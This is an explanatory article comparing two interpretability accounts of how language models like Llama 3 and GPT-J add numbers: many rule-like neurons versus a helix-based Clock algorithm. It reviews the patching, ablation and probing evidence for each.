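# Can a Clean Algorithm and a Bag of Heuristics Both Faithfully Describe One Network?

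## Two accounts of how language models add numbers

Large language models can do simple arithmetic although nobody programmed them to. Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, continues the prompt "18 + 4 =" with "22" in a single pass through the network, without writing out any steps. Training adjusted billions of weights until the model predicted text well, and this produced some procedure for adding. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover such procedures by examining the network's internals. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

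Two groups have studied how language models add, partly in the same models, and they describe the procedure differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, October 2024) argues that a model answers by adding up the effects of many neurons, each of which applies one simple rule. One neuron might favour every answer between 20 and 30, and another every answer that ends in 2. The model answers "22" because the total of these small contributions is highest for that number.

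Four months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that a model represents each number as a position on a helix, a line wound into a coil. The model then adds two numbers by combining their angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

We call the first description the *heuristic account* and the second the *geometric account*. A heuristic is a simple rule, such as "the sum ends in 2".

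### From the prompt to the answer

A model splits text into units called tokens. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number up to about a thousand, so it splits "18 + 4 =" into the four tokens "18", "+", "4" and "=". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then updates these vectors layer by layer. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that appears in both papers, has 28 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

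Each layer has two parts, an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and both work by addition. If $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $a$ is what the attention part contributes and $m$ what the MLP contributes. The running total is the *residual stream*. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back in.

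Attention heads move information from one token position to another. The model needs them because it produces its answer at the last position, the "=", where the vector initially contains no information about 18 or 4. Both papers found that a small number of heads bring the two numbers to that position and that MLPs then do most of the computation that turns them into an answer. The papers differ on what happens inside the MLPs.

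An MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, 16,384 per layer in GPT-J. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get a number, its *activation*. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. The Llama models use a variant, the gated MLP, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through the nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other to get its activation. A neuron for the rule "the sum ends in 2" would have a high activation at the "=" of "18 + 4 =" and "15 + 7 =", and a low one at the "=" of "18 + 5 =".

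The geometric account uses directions instead. A direction is a weighted combination of many entries of a vector, and several directions span a subspace, such as a plane. Suppose that in some plane the numbers lie on a circle according to their last digit. Then 18 is at eight tenths of a turn and 4 is at four tenths. Adding these gives twelve tenths, or one full turn plus two tenths, which is the position of 2, 12 and 22. This circle has a *period* of 10 because it repeats every ten numbers. To tell 22 from 12, the model needs something more, such as a circle with a longer period.

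No single neuron has to correspond to such a plane, so researchers may not find it by going through a network's neurons one at a time. They may have to search for directions instead. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the units that interpretability researchers use, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) point out that there are infinitely many directions, so finding one means fitting extra parameters that are not part of the network. But they also note that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is a reason to look beyond neurons.

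After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "=" into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Since the final vector is the sum of everything the layers have added, many neurons that each raise the logit of "22" slightly can together make "22" the most probable token.

To find out which parts of the network matter for addition, researchers intervene by setting some part of it to a value they choose and letting the rest run. In *activation patching*, that value comes from another prompt. For example, Nikankin and colleagues would run the model on "18 + 4 =" but replace one MLP's output with the output it had produced on "21 + 17 =". If "22" then becomes less probable and "38" more probable, the answer depends on something in that MLP's output.

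Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the other way round. They would run the model on an altered prompt such as "31 + 4 =", put back the vector that "18" had produced at the position of the first number, and measure how far this brought back the original answer:

$$LD = \text{logit}_{\text{patched}}(22) - \text{logit}_{\text{altered}}(22)$$

They could also put back an artificial vector computed from the formula for a helix. If it works nearly as well as the real one, the helix has captured most of what the model uses.

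*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. It can show that a component is needed. It can also show that a set of components is enough, if the model still answers "22" after researchers ablate everything else. A *circuit* is a minimal set of connected components that performs a task. As Mueller and colleagues mention, when researchers remove one attention head, others sometimes make up for it, so a small drop in accuracy does not prove that the head was unused.

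### How far the papers studied the same network

Kantamneni and Tegmark say their choice of three models follows the earlier paper. Two of them, the open models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, are the same. The third differs slightly, because the earlier paper used Llama3-8B and they used Llama3.1-8B, a later release with different weights.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
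| Main model | Llama3-8B | GPT-J |
| Other models | Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B |
| Operations | addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | addition (other tasks only to test the helix) |
| Operands | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Largest result allowed | 1,000 in Llama 3, 520 in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B | 198 |
| Prompt | the bare sum | an instruction or a statement, then the sum |
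| GPT-J's accuracy on addition | 23% | 80.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on addition | 30% | 77.2% |
| Llama's accuracy on addition | 97% (Llama3-8B) | 98.0% (Llama3.1-8B) |

Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations and found that the important neurons differ a good deal from one operation to the next. They therefore treated each operation as a separate circuit at the level of neurons, so one can compare their addition circuit on its own.

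The range of numbers is a bigger difference. Operands from 0 to 300 make 90,601 possible pairs, and both numbers are below 100 in only 10,000 of them. About eight in nine of the earlier paper's possible addition prompts therefore contain a three-digit number. Kantamneni and Tegmark left such numbers out partly because GPT-J appears to represent them differently. The main line along which its number vectors vary has a sharp break at 100. Both ranges include "18 + 4 =", but the geometric account, as they tested it, does not cover "180 + 40 =".

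The two papers also worded their prompts differently. For GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, Kantamneni and Tegmark put "Output ONLY a number." before the sum because the bare sum gave significantly worse results. Nikankin and colleagues used the bare sum so that their circuit would contain only parts with a direct role in arithmetic. GPT-J's accuracy was 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' paper and 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's, but since both the wording and the range differed, the two figures do not show how much each contributed. Both groups ran their patching experiments only on prompts that the model answered correctly, so Nikankin and colleagues excluded more than three quarters of GPT-J's addition prompts before patching.

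Both papers also studied some models in more depth than others. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked all three of their models for helices, but they traced individual heads, MLPs and neurons only in GPT-J, whose simpler MLPs make neurons easier to interpret. Nikankin and colleagues did their most detailed work on Llama3-8B and repeated the main experiments on their other models. Each account looks weaker on the kind of model the other paper studied most closely. Removing the rule-like neurons did less damage in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B than in Llama3-70B, and the helix for the sum explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that some of the neurons reported for Llama3-8B have patterns unlike any they had seen in GPT-J, and they think Llama3.1-8B probably adds by a modified method.

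Some of the disagreement may come from differences between networks, because the best evidence for the two accounts comes from different models, a Llama model and GPT-J. The fairest comparison uses GPT-J on sums of numbers below 100, where both groups studied single neurons. Even there, the earlier paper studied a neuron's value after the nonlinear function, while the later paper studied its value before the function.

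### Three questions in one

Whether an algorithm and a bag of heuristics can both faithfully describe one network is really three questions:

1. Do both descriptions pass their tests?
2. Do they contradict each other?
3. Is one of them better?

Researchers test a description of a network by intervening on the network and checking how closely the result matches the description's prediction. *Faithfulness* is the usual word for how well the two match, and it only has meaning relative to a measure and a set of tests. Nikankin and colleagues measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly compare the effect of an artificial helix vector with that of the real one. A high score on either measure supports the account being tested, but the scores are not on a common scale.

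The two papers appear to contradict each other. The earlier one concludes that models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", while the later one presents its result as striking evidence that models learn complex mathematical algorithms from ordinary text. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of addition in a Llama 3 model, sorts previous research into two opposing camps, an algorithmic one that includes the helix and a heuristic one.

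The two groups may disagree partly because they use the word "algorithm" differently. Nikankin and colleagues mean something like the column addition that children learn, which works for any numbers, and they treat the models' mistakes as a sign that the models have no such algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark credit GPT-J with an algorithm even though it gets about a fifth of their sums wrong. They suspect that it executes the algorithm badly at the step that turns the finished helix into an answer.

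Neither group entirely rules out the other's account. The earlier paper accepts that models use periodic features of numbers, but only as part of the mechanism, and the later one accepts that its algorithm may be one method among several. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), a more recent paper on how models compare quantities such as lengths and weights, also accepts that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

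But "coexist" can mean two things. A network might contain two separate mechanisms whose contributions add up at the end, in which case each paper has found only part of the process. Or it might contain one mechanism that the two papers describe in different terms, one neuron by neuron and the other by the shapes that the neurons' outputs form together. A neuron that favours sums ending in 2, for example, responds with a period of 10, so it could fit both descriptions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines single neurons and number circles together in Llama-3.1-8B, with 18 + 4 = 22 as one worked example, and its results bear directly on which possibility is correct.

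Even if both descriptions passed every test and turned out to be compatible, that would not settle which is better. "Better" might mean more accurate about how the network is organised, or it might mean more useful, which depends on the purpose. A few circles and a line are easier to keep in mind than hundreds of neurons, but somebody who wants to know why a model got a particular sum wrong may need the neurons.

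## The heuristic account: neurons that each apply a simple rule

According to the heuristic account, single neurons follow simple rules, the effects of many such neurons add up to the answer, and no single algorithm is at work. Nikankin and colleagues have strong evidence that the model needs these neurons to do arithmetic correctly, and fairly good evidence that most of them follow recognisable rules. Their evidence against a single algorithm is much less direct.

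### Finding the neurons that matter

For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues paired 100 prompts with random prompts that have different answers. They then patched one component at a time, either a whole MLP or a single attention head, at one token position. If $P$ is the probability of an answer before patching and $P^*$ the probability after it, the effect of patching from "21 + 17 =" into "18 + 4 =" is

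$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38)-P(38)}{P(38)}+\frac{P(22)-P^*(22)}{P^*(22)}\right]$$

A patch that doubles the probability of "38" and halves that of "22" scores 1, and a patch that changes neither scores 0. Both terms are relative changes, so a component could score highly by slightly raising the probability of a very unlikely answer. However, when Nikankin and colleagues repeated the measurement with logits, the same components scored highest.

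In Llama3-8B, very few attention heads had a large effect, and six were enough for addition. One copies the first operand to the last position, another the second operand, and another the operator. The MLPs mattered more. The first MLP had its effect at the operands and the operator, where it seems to add information about each number. For example, one of its neurons is active for numbers near 17 or 170, and another for numbers that end in 8. The MLPs in the middle and late layers had their effect at the "=".

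To check this circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with averages. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 averaged across the four operations and 0.97 for addition, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with everything averaged out scores 0. The score compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit, so 0.96 does not mean the circuit gets 96% of arithmetic problems right.

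To find where the answer appears, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, at every layer and position to predict the answer from the vector there. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The last attention head in the addition circuit is also in layer 16, so the MLPs must do most of the remaining computation. The other models showed the same pattern, with the answer becoming readable from layer 17 of 28 in GPT-J and from layer 39 of 80 in Llama3-70B.

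Written neuron by neuron, the contribution of the MLP in layer $l$ is

$$m^{l}=\sum_{n} h^{l}_{n}\,v^{l}_{n}$$

where $h_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $v_n$ is its fixed output vector. This let Nikankin and colleagues patch neurons one by one. Most had almost no effect. When they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the middle and late layers, about 1.5% of the total, and averaged out the rest, faithfulness stayed high. That makes 3,200 neurons per operation across 16 layers.

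### Do single neurons follow rules?

For each important neuron, the researchers drew a heatmap of its activation at the "=" for every pair of operands from 0 to 300. Many heatmaps had patterns that a person can name. A neuron that responds to the size of the first operand produces a straight band, and one that responds to the size of the sum produces a diagonal band, because the sum is constant along a diagonal. From such pictures they drew up a list of rule types:

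| Rule type | What the neuron responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval | the sum is between 20 and 30 |
| Remainder | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | the sum leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | an operand or the result fits a three-digit template | the sum ends in 2 |
| Identical operands | the two operands are equal | 18 + 18 |
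| Several results (division only) | the result is in a small set of unrelated numbers | the result is 4, 5 or 7 |

The prompt "18 + 4 =" fits the first three examples.

An algorithm then tested each neuron against each rule. For example, the rule "the sum ends in 2" fits 9,060 of the 90,601 possible addition prompts, so the algorithm took the 9,060 prompts on which the neuron was strongest and counted how many fit the rule. If at least 60% of them (5,436 prompts) did, the neuron got the label.

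For rules about the result, "strongest" also depends on the neuron's output vector. The algorithm uses a technique called the *logit lens* to convert that vector into logits, which show which numbers the neuron makes more probable. It then multiplies the neuron's activation on each prompt by the logit of that prompt's correct answer. A neuron scores well only if it is active on the right prompts and makes their correct answers more probable.

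With this procedure, Nikankin and colleagues assigned at least one rule to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. For example, one neuron in layer 31 most favours the numbers 254, 255, 253 and 256. They gave it three labels: sums from 240 to 270, sums from 250 to 300, and sums with a 5 in the tens place. Each label describes roughly, but not exactly, what the neuron does.

The threshold affects how impressive the 91% is. The researchers chose 0.6 by checking matches by hand and balancing false labels against missed ones, because there is no list of correct labels to compare with. This threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron with random activations would score about 0.1 on "the sum ends in 2", because a tenth of all prompts fit, but about 0.5 on "the first operand is even", which is not far below the threshold. Each neuron also has many chances to match a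 rule. The remainder rules alone include 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, each of which can apply to either operand or to the result.

Nikankin and colleagues mention a related limitation. People chose the rule types by looking at heatmaps, and people tend to find the patterns they already have names for. The neurons without a label may follow rules that nobody thought to include, and a familiar rule may only approximate what some of the labelled neurons do.

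If a neuron applies a rule about numbers, the rule should not depend on the problem's wording. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in three Llama 3 models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. They posed the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and ranked the neurons separately for each format. In Llama-3-8B, 784 neurons were among the most important for addition in all three formats. They then ran the labelling procedure once per format and compared the labels.

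For addition, 594 of the 784 shared neurons matched some type of rule, and 53.9% of those had exactly the same types in all three formats. The other operations were between 20% and 25%, which brought the average down to 30.6%. These figures are still well above chance. When Naganna and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels for addition, only about 5% agreed. Exact agreement is also a strict standard, because a neuron can have several labels and one extra label in one format breaks the match. On a more lenient measure, the share of a neuron's labels that all three formats have in common, addition scored 0.75 and the average was 0.64.

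In another respect the test was lenient, because Naganna and colleagues compared families of rules, such as "remainder of the sum", rather than specific rules. A neuron that switched from responding to even sums to responding to sums that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 would count as consistent. Their results therefore suggest that many neurons keep the same general role across formats, at least for addition, but don't show that each neuron keeps its specific rule.

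### Do the effects add up to the answer?

Nikankin and colleagues tested this with two ablation experiments. In the first, they removed one rule at a time by setting the activation of every neuron labeled with that rule to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. For most rules, it fell less on the prompts that did not fit.

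When the neurons for a rule that applied to a prompt were removed, the model still answered correctly about two thirds of the time. The researchers give two reasons. Some neurons are inactive on prompts where their rule predicts activity, so removing them has no effect there. Every prompt also fits several rules, so other neurons can still make the right answer the most likely one. The second reason is what one would expect if many small effects add up, but it also makes the experiment a weak test, because almost any remaining accuracy would be compatible with it.

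Their second experiment is more convincing. For each prompt, they listed every rule it fits and ablated the neurons that best matched those rules. For "18 + 4 =", these might include neurons for sums between 20 and 30, for sums that end in 2 and for even operands. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules the prompt did not fit. Accuracy fell much further when they removed the neurons whose rules applied, so the labels predict which neurons the model needs for a given sum. The difference cannot simply be due to the targeted neurons being important in general, because the control neurons also came from the set that matters for arithmetic.

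Naganna and colleagues looked for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, such as Python code and symbols. They then copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, at the last position only. Copying roughly the top 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They think the model uses one circuit for all formats and fails when that circuit is in the wrong state. But these neurons are in the layers that write the answer, so copying their activations may do little more than copy the answer. The experiment supports the heuristic account by showing that this small set of neurons is enough to determine the answer, but it is weaker evidence about how they compute it.

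The logit of "22" is a sum of many contributions, but the later ones depend on the earlier ones, so "adding up" is also slightly too simple a description. Nikankin and colleagues distinguish between *direct* heuristics, where the neuron promotes the correct results, and *indirect* ones, where it responds to a single operand and writes information that later layers can use. One neuron in layer 17 is active when an operand leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. The numbers its output vector promotes include 2, 542 and 792, which resemble the operands it responds to, not the sums. Such a neuron probably helps because later neurons read its output.

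### Is there really no algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues state this claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the title and abstract they rule out a robust algorithm, while in the introduction they say only that models "may not be employing a single, cohesive algorithm". They base part of their argument on the models' mistakes, but a model that executes an algorithm imprecisely would make mistakes too.

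Nikankin and colleagues' other argument comes from training. They wanted to know whether the rule-like neurons had replaced an earlier mechanism, so they examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during training and published. They used checkpoints at every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the first at which the model was reasonably good at arithmetic, to the final one at step 143,000.

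Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the model relied on a different, algorithmic mechanism earlier in training. The final model's rule-like neurons appeared gradually, and at each earlier checkpoint the ones already present accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rule-like neurons contributed. At every checkpoint, ablating the 25 neurons per layer that best matched the rules brought accuracy close to zero. On their project page, they conclude that another mechanism based on an algorithm is "unlikely".

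This is reasonable evidence against a separate algorithm that runs elsewhere in the network and could produce answers without these neurons. But the neurons themselves could still be parts of an algorithm, since removing them would then do just as much damage. Pythia-6.9B is also a poor test case because it gets most of the addition prompts wrong. Even a clear result there would not show how the far more accurate Llama3-8B adds.

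The same problem affects the ablation experiments. A child adding 18 and 4 in columns adds 8 and 4 to get 12, writes down 2, and carries 1. A network that worked this way would need some part that is active when the sum ends in 2. If that part were a single neuron, it would be labeled "the sum ends in 2", and ablating it would hurt performance on exactly those sums. The heuristic account predicts rule-like neurons, but some algorithms would produce them too. To tell the two apart, one would have to specify an algorithm and test whether the network's neurons behave as its steps require. Nikankin and colleagues did not do this, so this claim has the least direct support of the three.

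*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* comes closer to such a test, though for a different task. The researchers asked models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. An exact method would convert both to the same unit. A heuristic method would check separately which number is larger and which unit is larger, then weigh the two results. The researchers fitted simple statistical models based on each method to the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. When the two quantities were nearly equal, the separate checks explained 76% of the variation in its preferences, and the converted quantities explained about 4%. Interventions on the model's activations also supported the heuristic method. The researchers say they have not completely ruled out other explanations.

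For addition, the most relevant challenge comes from *Modular Arithmetic* (2025). Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama3-8B and other models whose activations depend on one digit position, and sorted them into groups for units, tens and hundreds. Then they patched one group at a time. For example, they ran the model on "347 + 231 =", where the answer is 578, but gave the units group its activations from "261 + 512 =", where the answer is 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the model should answer 573. In Llama3-8B, patching changed the answer as intended for 51% of pairs with the units group, 33% with the tens group and 68.5% with the hundreds group.

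Baeumel and colleagues then looked at the neurons most sensitive to each digit position and found the same kinds of rules that Nikankin and colleagues had found. Most of the rules matched their group's digit position. For example, a neuron for even sums was in the units group, and one for sums from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the rule-like neurons may be fragments of a digit-by-digit procedure.

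That would make the rules and the procedure two views of one mechanism, but there is still little evidence for it. Baeumel and colleagues describe their analysis of individual neurons as small and qualitative. Their groups are also large, including on average about 60% of the neurons in a layer of Llama3-8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The procedure also lacks a step for carrying. When the researchers patched in a units group from a sum with a carry, the last digit tended to change but the tens digit usually did not go up by one. Something else in the network must handle carries, which are needed even to add 18 and 4.

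Feucht and colleagues offer a more specific proposal for how rule-like neurons could work together. They found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups by period and jointly compute the sum.

The answer for Llama 3 may not hold for every language model. Nikankin and colleagues point out that they only studied models that store a number such as 347 as one token, whereas the methods people learn at school depend on separate digits. Baeumel and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 9B, which has a token for each digit and writes its answers one digit at a time. After "347 + 231 =" it only has to produce the 5. At that point they found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller one for the tens that mostly disappears after a few layers, and none for the units. Llama 3 has to produce "578" all at once, so the two models have different problems to solve.

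## The geometric account: numbers as positions on a helix

Nikankin and colleagues began with single neurons and looked for the rule each one follows. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead studied the shape that the vectors representing numbers form as the numbers increase. Their interventions in GPT-J strongly support the claim that this shape is a helix. The evidence that the model adds by combining angles is less direct, because they could not isolate that computation.

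### The formula

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the whole numbers up to 360 and collected the vectors after its first layer. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into repeating waves, and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found such waves, which they call Fourier features. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that, for numbers below 100, the vectors' position along their main direction of variation changes almost linearly with the number.

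A helix combines the two patterns, since a point on it goes round in circles while moving steadily forward. If $h_a$ is the vector for the number $a$, the formula is

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top},\qquad B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. $B(a)$ is a list of nine values that depend only on the number. The matrix $C$ has a column for each of them, and each column is a direction in the model's activation space. The researchers fitted $C$ separately for each layer by linear regression. With a single period, the formula would describe an ordinary helix. With four, it describes four circles that share one line.

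Each circle records something different about a number. The last three columns give positions as fractions of a full turn:

| Period | What the position records | 18 | 4 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | whether the number is even or odd | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | the remainder after division by 5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| 10 | the last digit | 8/10 | 4/10 | 2/10 |
| 100 | the last two digits | 18/100 | 4/100 | 22/100 |

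In every row, the positions of 18 and 4 add up to the position of 22 if we ignore whole turns. At period 2 the "circle" is only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because $\sin(\pi a)$ is zero for every whole number $a$. All four periods divide 100, so 22 and 122 have the same position on every circle and differ only in the linear part of the formula.

The researchers chose the periods partly by judgment. They included a period of 100 because its wave was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. The wave with period 2 disappears if the Fourier transform includes one more number, but they kept it because it mattered in their later experiments.

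Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles, rather than a line alone, because circles protect against imprecision. On the circle with period 100, 22 and 23 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but they are 36 degrees apart at period 10 and on opposite sides at period 2. As a preliminary test, the researchers fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors and added numbers along it. The line fitted extremely well ($R^2$ = 0.997), but it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% of them right.

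### Patching in an artificial number

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" patches vectors computed from the helix formula into altered prompts. In "31 + 4 =", for example, replacing the vector for 31 with one for 18 should raise the logit of "22". At the best layer, real vectors raised the logit of the intended answer by 8.34 on average, and computed vectors raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much.

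They compared this with two other ways of describing a number with nine values. The first was principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the nine directions along which the real vectors vary most. The second was a polynomial, which replaces the sines and cosines with $a^2$, $a^3$ and so on up to $a^9$. PCA is a demanding baseline because it starts from the model's real vector, whereas the helix formula receives only the number. The researchers also tried five other tasks:

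| Task | Real vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix clearly beat both baselines. Most of its effect came from the circles, which scored 6.83 without the linear part. PCA did better on three of the other tasks, so GPT-J's number vectors must contain something useful that the formula leaves out.

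A formula with nine adjustable directions might fit almost any set of vectors. To check this, the researchers shuffled the numbers, so that the vector for 18 might be labeled 63, and fitted the helix again. Patching in the shuffled helix had no meaningful effect on the answer. They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its vectors for the remaining 20%, and it still beat PCA. Removing the helix's directions from the model's vectors harmed addition about as much as removing the vectors altogether.

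Together, these experiments are strong evidence that GPT-J reads the numbers it adds from something very close to this helix. But they test only how the model stores 18, so any procedure for adding 4 that took its inputs from the helix's circles would have passed.

### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the *Clock algorithm*, a method that other researchers had first described in small networks trained on modular addition. Counting GPT-J's layers from 0 to 27, it has four steps:

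1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own token positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for $a+b$, with some help from attention heads.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few heads turn that helix into logits.

The addition happens in the third step. The linear part is easy, because a layer can add 18 and 4 by adding two vectors. The circles are harder, because adding the cosines of two angles does not give the cosine of their sum. The correct formula, which the researchers think models use in some form, requires multiplication:

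$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

Here $x=2\pi a/T$ and $y=2\pi b/T$. With a period of 10, 18 is at 288 degrees and 4 is at 144 degrees. The product of the cosines is −0.25 and the product of the sines is −0.56, so the formula gives 0.31. That is the cosine of 72 degrees, or two tenths of a turn, which is the correct angle for 22. A similar formula gives the sine, and the model would need both to determine the position.

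### Tracing the steps through GPT-J

For the second step, the researchers looked for the heads that matter at the last position. Patching 20 of the model's 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of these 20 attend to the two numbers and pass on their helices. Five, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, read the helix for the sum and write to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, do some of both. Replacing the heads' real outputs with fitted helices of the appropriate kind preserved almost 80% of the effect.

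The MLPs matter more than the heads. Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs was enough to get 95% of the effect of patching them all. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for $a+b$ fits the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and those outputs affect the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19, the helix fits less well, and more of the effect goes directly to the logits. This pattern would be expected if the earlier MLPs build the helix and the later ones read it. At some layers, the nine-value formula for $a+b$ describes the whole vector at the "=" better than PCA with 27 directions.

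Kantamneni and Tegmark then examined single neurons. They estimated each neuron's importance and kept the top 4,587, about 1% of the total. With the others set to their averages, the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. They described each neuron's input, meaning its weighted sum before the nonlinear function, as

$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t\in\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\Big[c_t\,t+\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}c_{T,t}\cos\big(\tfrac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\big)\Big]$$

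Each neuron has its own values of $c$ and $d$, 27 constants in all, which have to account for its input on 10,000 different sums. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with inputs computed from these fitted constants, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. The terms for $a$ and $b$ dominated in layers 14 to 18, and the terms for $a+b$ dominated in later layers, which is the same division of labour as in the MLPs.

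The model's mistakes also seem to fit this account. When GPT-J answers with a wrong number, that number is 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%, so the last digit is usually right. The researchers suspect the last step rather than a failure to carry, because answers 10 too low were not significantly more common when the sum needed a carry. The final logits often rise and fall with a period of 10, so "12" and "32" also score highly when the answer is "22".

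These mistakes do not favour one account over the other, though. A neuron for "the sum ends in 2" would also promote 12 and 32. The paper reports no significant link with carrying, but that result is too weak to support its claim to have falsified that explanation.

### The missing multiplication

The researchers find a helix for each number before layer 14 and a helix for the sum by layer 18. They say they don't know how the MLPs compute the sum's helix from the other two. They suspect that the model uses the cosine formula, but they could not find that formula's products in the network.

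The neuron experiment does not fill this gap, because it describes what the neurons receive and not what they do with it. A weighted sum can combine $\cos x$ and $\cos y$ only by adding them. The product has to come from the nonlinear function that follows. Squaring would work, for example, because

$$(\cos x+\cos y)^2=\cos^2 x+2\cos x\cos y+\cos^2 y$$

GPT-J does not square its inputs, but many neurons with another nonlinear function could together approximate a product. They could also compute the helix for $a+b$ in some other way. Small networks trained on modular addition sometimes use a different method, the "Pizza" algorithm, which Kantamneni and Tegmark mention as a reason to think the Clock may be one of several methods.

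This weakens their inference that all three of their models use the Clock algorithm. They treat the helix for $a+b$ as compelling evidence for it, since producing that helix is the algorithm's central step. But the helix only shows the form of the result, and the patching experiments at the "=" would give the same results if a different computation ended in that form.

### Evidence from other models

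The helix for the sum fit less well in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, although the helix for each number also worked in Llama. The researchers attribute this to Llama's gated MLPs, which may make other methods of adding possible, but they did not test this explanation.

Later work by Feucht and colleagues gives the geometric account more support in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained linear probes that could reliably read the sine and cosine of the sum from the model's vectors for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The helix formula does not include periods 20 and 50, which may partly explain its poor fit. In the layer where the model computes the sum, the researchers then changed the angles to match a different sum, and the model's answers shifted to that sum.

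The same angles worked for other tasks. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 with its ordinary addition mechanism and later converts 14 into February. But Feucht and colleagues had to make the altered circles ten times their normal size to get these results. They think the periodic features alone may not fully override what the later layers compute.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, measured how much of the effect the periodic features account for. They searched for a small subspace in which swapping a model's values for those from another sum also swaps its answer, then ranked the directions in this subspace by how closely they matched the periodic features. Swapping only the 11 closest directions had about 84% of the effect of swapping the full subspace in Llama3.1-8B, but only about 23% in Gemma4-12B-it,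 a newer model from Google. Setting the periodic features directly made the intended number the top answer in 52% of cases in Llama, but only about 5% in Gemma, which is no better than chance.

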